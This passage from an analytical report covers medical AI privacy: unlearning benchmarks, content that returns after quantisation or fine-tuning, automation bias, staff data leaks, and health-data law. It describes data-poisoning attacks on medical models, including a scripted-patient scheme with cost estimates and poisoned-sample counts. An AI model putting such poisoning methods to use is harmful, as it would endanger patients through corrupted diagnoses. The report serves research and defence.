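An unlearned model should behave like one trained without the forget set. Xu and colleagues did not train such a model, although with about 4,000 samples it should have been practical. The original LLaVA-Med is a poor substitute because it had not learned how to answer SLAKE's questions; fine-tuning raised its ROUGE score on unseen test questions from 8.0 to 73.1. A model fine-tuned only on the retain set would apply much of that skill to the forget set and might score well above the original's 19.4 there. "I don't know" tuning scored 25.5, so it may have removed more than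 it should.

In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) trained text models to predict ten common diagnoses from hospital notes in MIMIC-III, then removed 64 of about 30,000 records. On those 64 records, the original model had an F1 score of 0.63 and a model retrained without them, which is the target for unlearning, scored 0.62. The retrained model could still diagnose the removed patients because it had learned from the other patients' records. In a test with 128 records, gradient ascent alone reduced the score to 0.06 on every set of patients. Adding a term for the remaining records brought it to 0.60, the same as retraining.

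Membership inference was no help as a check there, because it could barely detect the records even before the researchers removed them.

### Later medical benchmarks

*Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (Wu, Patil and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison with a retrained model that MLLMU-Med lacks. Its benchmark, MedForget, has 20,480 questions about 1,024 chest X-rays from 64 patients in MIMIC-CXR, whom the researchers divided among eight invented hospitals. A removal request can cover a hospital, a patient, one examination or one section of a report. The table shows the results of removing data from a quarter of the hospitals from Lingshu, a medical multimodal model. Scores in the first two columns combine GPT-4o's ratings of factual accuracy with word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100.

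| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, nothing removed | 98.1 | 98.3 | 99.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 19.1 | 97.6 | 68.6% |
| Gradient difference | 42.2 | 53.8 | 98.8% |
| KL minimisation | 43.4 | 47.7 | 98.5% |
| CHIP | 38.6 | 53.2 | 98.2% |

CHIP is the researchers' own method. It compares the model's internal activity for the hospital to be removed with its activity for similar hospitals, and finds the directions in which they differ. It then removes those directions from selected weights W by calculating

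W_new = (I − QQᵀ)W,

where the columns of Q are the directions and I leaves everything else unchanged. CHIP had the largest gap between the forget and retain sets, at 14.6 points, but the gap for the retrained model was 78.5.

The comparison makes the losses on the retain set look somewhat worse than necessary. Wu and colleagues tuned every method to score roughly 45 to 60 on that set, so gentler settings would have preserved more and removed less. Eight of the 20 questions per image also asked which examination, patient or hospital the image came from, and losing those answers does not make a model worse at medicine. On a separate set of medical questions, CHIP's score fell only from 60.3 to 57.5 after it removed hospital-level data, but from 57.7 to 36.3 after it removed patient-level data.

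*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only unlearning on a larger scale, with 70,560 questions about 8,820 published patient notes. When randomly chosen patients were removed, two of the four methods left nearly all of their information in the model, and KL minimisation made the model repeat meaningless tokens. New questions about the removed patients could still bring out details from their notes, because the methods had mostly suppressed the answers to particular questions.

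When Davoudi and colleagues removed only cancer patients' data, two removal methods' scores on the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 as the share of all patients removed rose from 5 to 25 per cent. Scores for patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. They warn that deletion requests could worsen care for people who never made one. However, they tested with questions about details of individual notes, so the drop could partly reflect weaker memorisation of the remaining cancer patients' notes rather than weaker knowledge of cancer.

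Deletion requests will also arrive one after another. *ICU-Bench* (2026) simulates this with 500 medical reports and 500 labour contracts. A model must forget seven people in each of 100 successive rounds.

### Content learned in pretraining

MLLMU-Med and MedForget both add the unwanted content by fine-tuning, which probably makes it easier to remove. Chew and colleagues compared invented people and landmarks, added by fine-tuning, with real ones that two general multimodal models had already learned. In one test, unlearning removed most of the invented content within the first epoch but removed the real content much more slowly.

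They also prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must damage something else. Suppose the model's score on the target has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit changes that score by at most K. The weights must then move at least γ/K. If a move of length d lowers the score on other subjects by at least (μ/2)d² − ε₀d, the damage is at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K.

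μ measures how closely the target is tied to other knowledge, and ε₀ measures how much the model could still have improved on the other subjects. The damage is certain only if ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K). Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the d² term is a strong assumption, so harmless removal may still be possible in some models.

Their experiments also showed that a method can break the link between an image and a subject without removing the model's information about the subject. After one method, Qwen3-VL answered only 2.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly when shown an image of the subject, but 83.9 per cent when given the subject's name in text. A medical model might similarly fail to name Ana Ruiz from her X-ray but still give her diagnosis when prompted with her name.

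The ranking of methods depended on the training settings. KL minimisation did clearly worse than another method at one learning rate and clearly better at a rate five times higher. Xu and colleagues describe one group of settings for each task, so their ranking might also change if they tuned each method separately.

### Whether removed content returns

*OFFSIDE* used unlearning methods to try to remove rumours from models, then trained the models further on corrected facts. After unlearning with KL minimisation, this training raised the score for the removed content from 0.57 to 4.55 out of 10. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the score rose to 8.49, about the same as for a model that had skipped unlearning. The paper concludes that the methods had only hidden the rumours. Some of the increase may be harmless, because 8 of the 14 questions about each image concerned true facts, such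 as a player's height, which the further training taught again.

None of the unlearning methods removed a rumour that was visible in the image, because the model could still read it from the image, whatever its weights contained. For the same reason, unlearning would not stop a medical model from reading a patient's name written on an X-ray.

Compressing a model can restore unlearned content without any new training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often store each weight less precisely, a process called quantisation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that many unlearning methods change the weights only slightly to protect useful skills, and 4-bit storage can erase those changes. For example, if the compressed format allowed only multiples of 0.1, a weight that unlearning had moved from 0.52 to 0.54 would be rounded to 0.5, just as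 it would have been before unlearning. Eight-bit storage is more precise and preserved more of the unlearning.

The problem varies by method and kind of content. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method whose removal of news articles and books survived 4-bit compression. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the removal of specific content was much less stable under compression than the removal of hazardous knowledge. Patient records are closer to specific content than to hazardous knowledge, so a hospital that plans to run a compressed model should test the compressed version for the removed records, and again after any further fine-tuning.

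## Harm to patients and the legal duties of developers

Patients are harmed when someone acts on a model's false answer or uses disclosed information against them. Most of the privacy incidents reported in 2026 involved hospital staff who put patient data into AI tools. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical model. American and European law controls the use of patient data in detail but requires little specific testing for poisoned samples or memorised records.

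### From a wrong answer to an injury

Suppose a model drafts the report on Ana Ruiz's next X-ray and describes a tumour as an old scar. The radiologist signs the draft, and Ana's doctor, who sees only the report, doesn't order a CT scan. The tumour grows until she returns with symptoms. The signed report stays in the hospital's archive, where another developer may use it to train a model.

The number of errors that reach patients depends heavily on how many doctors catch. If a model drafts 100,000 reports a year and 1 per cent contain a dangerous error, 200 of those errors get through when radiologists correct 80 per cent of them, and 400 when they correct 60 per cent.

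Experiments suggest that this check is weaker than hospitals might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested grades for mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

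Training in AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Both studies used far more wrong advice than a working model should give. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but a doctor who has seen a hundred good drafts may check the next one less carefully.

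Some patients use chatbots without having a doctor check the answers. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) describes people using the chatbot to interpret their records and investigate symptoms. The physician, Jordan Dale, wants patients to show him the conversation, partly because they often leave out details that would change the answer.

### From a disclosure to a loss

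The earlier example of an insurer raising a cancer survivor's premium is hypothetical. US law bars health insurers from charging more for an existing illness, but the ban does not cover life or disability insurance. US law also forbids most employers from rejecting applicants because of a disability, though applicants who never hear back rarely learn why. The histories of substance use that a model reproduced in the Yale experiment could damage someone's reputation with family or colleagues even if no insurer or employer is involved.

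Patients find such losses hard to prove. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) describes *Dinerstein v. Google*, an American lawsuit over years of de-identified records that the University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google to train a predictive algorithm. An appeals court dismissed the claim because the patient had not shown a concrete enough harm.

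### Records that staff put into AI tools

*Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed in November 2026 that people it did not name had entered patient information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission. The information came from its imaging service and from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) dates the entries to 10–20 June.

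| Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|
| Medical record numbers and the numbers that identify radiology exams | Patients' names |
| Dates and times of service | Addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses |
| Names of facilities and healthcare providers | Social Security numbers |
| Diagnoses, treatment plans, past procedures, medication and other clinical details | Financial details |

These records lack names but are still not de-identified. Record numbers and exact dates are both on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers, and anyone with access to the hospital's system could look up the patient.

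Weill Cornell discovered the problem on 6 September and published its notice on 5 November, 60 days later, the longest HIPAA allows for notifying patients of a breach. It reported no evidence of misuse or of unauthorised people seeing the data. It suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. Deleting the stored copies would not have changed a model already trained on the records, but nothing in the reports suggests that any operator had trained one.

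Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026). In Washington State, an employee of a mental health facility used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and drugs. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident at a second hospital affected four more. 葉 also cites a survey in which 40 per cent of hospital staff had noticed colleagues using unapproved AI tools and 20 per cent admitted using them.

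These are breaches of confidentiality, and none of them shows a model repeating a patient's data to a stranger. Public lists of AI incidents do not always make that difference clear. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, classifies a laboratory study of membership inference by Knolle and colleagues as an incident in which harm had already occurred.

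### The dispute over Foresight

The Foresight case concerned permission to use patient data. Researchers trained the model on the records of about 57 million people in England to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, such as a heart attack. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the model is based on Meta's Llama 2. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), the work took place entirely inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a controlled research platform.

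The records included data from general practitioners (GPs) that NHS England had collected for research on Covid-19. Two doctors' organisations, the BMA and the RCGP, said they had not known anyone was using the data to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing it and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it, and said strict controls kept the data secure (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

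The campaign group medConfidential then complained to the ICO. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argues that the project bypassed the independent reviews that NHS England had promised for GP data. It also disputes the claim that the training data was anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, but the dates of medical events remained. The group gives the example of a mother of three, whose children's birth dates would almost certainly single her out.

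The birthdays of three children are usually enough to identify their mother in England's medical records. Roughly 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day. If each woman's next two births were equally likely to fall on any of 1,000 days, the expected number of others who share both later dates with a particular mother is about 1,500 / 1,000², or 0.0015. Anyone who knew the children's birthdays and could search the records would find the rest of her medical history.

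But few people could search them, and there is no evidence that Foresight leaked anything. The secure environment offers protection because outsiders could not query or download the model. It does not address the doctors' complaint that the data was used for a purpose they had not agreed to.

According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the investigation report appears not to be public, and nobody has submitted Foresight for approval since the pause. The group adds that a research paper on the model contained no results because the team had not asked to export any before the pause. Foresight used coded records, but one of its lead researchers hoped to add clinicians' notes and scans later (King's College London, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, 2025). Adding them would bring Foresight closer to a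 multimodal model and give it more identifying detail to memorise.

### Poisoning scenarios and their numbers

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 41 security studies and uses them to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI note-taking software accurately records the visits, and the health system later trains its models on the notes, so the attacker never has to break into a computer. At $100 to $400 a person, the scheme would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

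The paper's main claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, usually with a success rate of at least 60 per cent, however large the training set. This range comes mostly from laboratory tests on general data, including standard collections of everyday images, and the language models had at most 13 billion weights. The range oversimplifies the risk for multimodal models, since attacks using small image patches mostly failed with about 200 poisoned samples in the LLaVA-1.5 tests described earlier. It is a useful warning that a large dataset does not guarantee safety, but developers should not assume that fewer than 100 poisoned samples are harmless or that 500 will always compromise a model.

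The estimates of detection time are less well supported. Abtahi and colleagues expect a poisoned X-ray model to go unnoticed in a hospital for 6 to 12 months, a model trained jointly by several hospitals for more than a year, and a model that allocates organs for three to five years. These figures are expert judgement, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody ran the attacks to time their discovery. The paper is also inconsistent about the typical range, which is 6 to 12 months in its summary and 12 to 24 months or more in its conclusion.

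In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says that the paper does not suggest such attacks are happening. The poisoning studies that Goh and colleagues cite are also experiments. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like ordinary error and few hospitals check for attacks.

### Does privacy law hide poisoning?

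Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law helps attackers. One hospital might see three scripted patients and suspect nothing, while a comparison across 20 hospitals could reveal the pattern. HIPAA and GDPR restrict such comparisons, and many institutions avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. As a result, they say, a hospital needs evidence to justify the analysis but can only get that evidence by doing it.

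Under HIPAA, one hospital can generally share identifiable records with another for quality checks only if both have treated the patient. De-identification can also remove the codes that would let an investigator trace a bad sample to its source.

The paper concedes that both HIPAA and GDPR permit processing for healthcare operations or legitimate security purposes, and calls the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". HIPAA also lets hospitals give patient information to a device's manufacturer when they report a suspected fault. GDPR allows the use of health data to keep care and medical devices safe where EU or national law provides for it.

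Many useful checks don't require identifiable records. Hospitals could run the same set of test images through their models and compare the answers, or share only monthly counts of errors by diagnosis. The scripted-patient attack is harder to check for because detecting it requires comparing individual visits. For most other attacks, a larger obstacle than privacy is probably that hospitals have no staff, budget or duty to run the checks.

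Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models side by side and investigating when they disagree in a pattern, such as only on one group of patients. They have not tested this against poisoning. The method would fail if the models shared a poisoned dataset or base model, as many medical models could.

### HIPAA's reach over developers

HIPAA binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A developer that processes identifiable records on a hospital's behalf is a business associate and needs a contract. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises providers to confirm that the contract covers the specific version of the AI product they use. These contracts do not permit unrestricted reuse of patient data for AI training (Whelan, *Protected health information and the AI gold rush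 putting it at risk*, 2026). The law presumes that a disclosure without permission is a reportable breach unless the hospital proves otherwise (CCSB, *Wade's Health Law Highlights for June 2, 2026*, 2026).

Much training data falls outside HIPAA. The law does not cover properly de-identified records, and it generally does not bind a developer that collects published case reports or receives records directly from patients, so it would not stop a company from training on Ana's case report. It also gives patients no general right to have their records erased, and its rules do not mention trained models. If a model can reproduce names from identifiable notes, as in the Yale experiment, a hospital that published the model could plausibly be disclosing PHI, but the rules do not specify how to test a model for such disclosure.

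### When a model counts as personal data in Europe

GDPR treats health data as a special category, so a developer needs both a general legal basis to process it and an additional one, such as explicit consent or a law permitting research. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people in it. GDPR might therefore not apply to a developer that receives coded scans, even though it applies to the hospital.

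In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, stated that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for this likelihood, but it lists attacks for developers to test, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text.

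An average score would be poor evidence under this standard, because a model can look safe overall while a few patients are highly exposed. The opinion does not cover the special rules for health data.

A patient in the EU can ask for their data to be erased, for example after withdrawing consent, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. The right to erasure does not apply to a model's weights if the model is truly anonymous, but otherwise the developer can receive a request that current unlearning methods cannot reliably fulfil. According to the opinion, regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the whole model.

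### Rules for AI products and medical devices

The EU's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside certification, to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components. As Abtahi and colleagues note, the Act does not prescribe a particular adversarial test.

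These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. They must publish a summary of their training content, but only developers of the most powerful models must carry out adversarial testing.

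In the United States, software intended to analyse medical images for diagnosis is a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to review it. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices. However, FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so makers can comply with the law in other ways.

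### Who must test for what

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Specific test for bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Providers, insurers and their contractors | Protect patient data and report breaches | None |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | Justify its use and support any claim that a model is anonymous | Privacy attacks suggested, with no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (not yet in force for devices) | Developers of high-risk systems | Control data quality and guard against poisoning | None prescribed |
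| US device law | Device makers | Show safety, effectiveness and cybersecurity | None prescribed |

None of these laws sets a maximum rate of memorisation or requires a privacy score for each patient. They also do not require developers to plant harmless test samples in their own data to check whether their data cleaning would catch an attack.

Goh and colleagues propose a division of labour that would fill part of the gap. Hospital security teams would verify developers' records of their data and the results of backdoor tests, and clinical committees would judge the model's medical reasoning on local cases. A failed model would go to investigators instead of simply being rejected, because the failure might be the first sign of an attack.

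Responsibility for the base model is the hardest to assign. A company that releases a base model for research, without claiming that it can diagnose patients, usually has no duty to submit it for FDA review. A firm that later builds a diagnostic product on the model has that duty for its product, but may not have access to the original training data.
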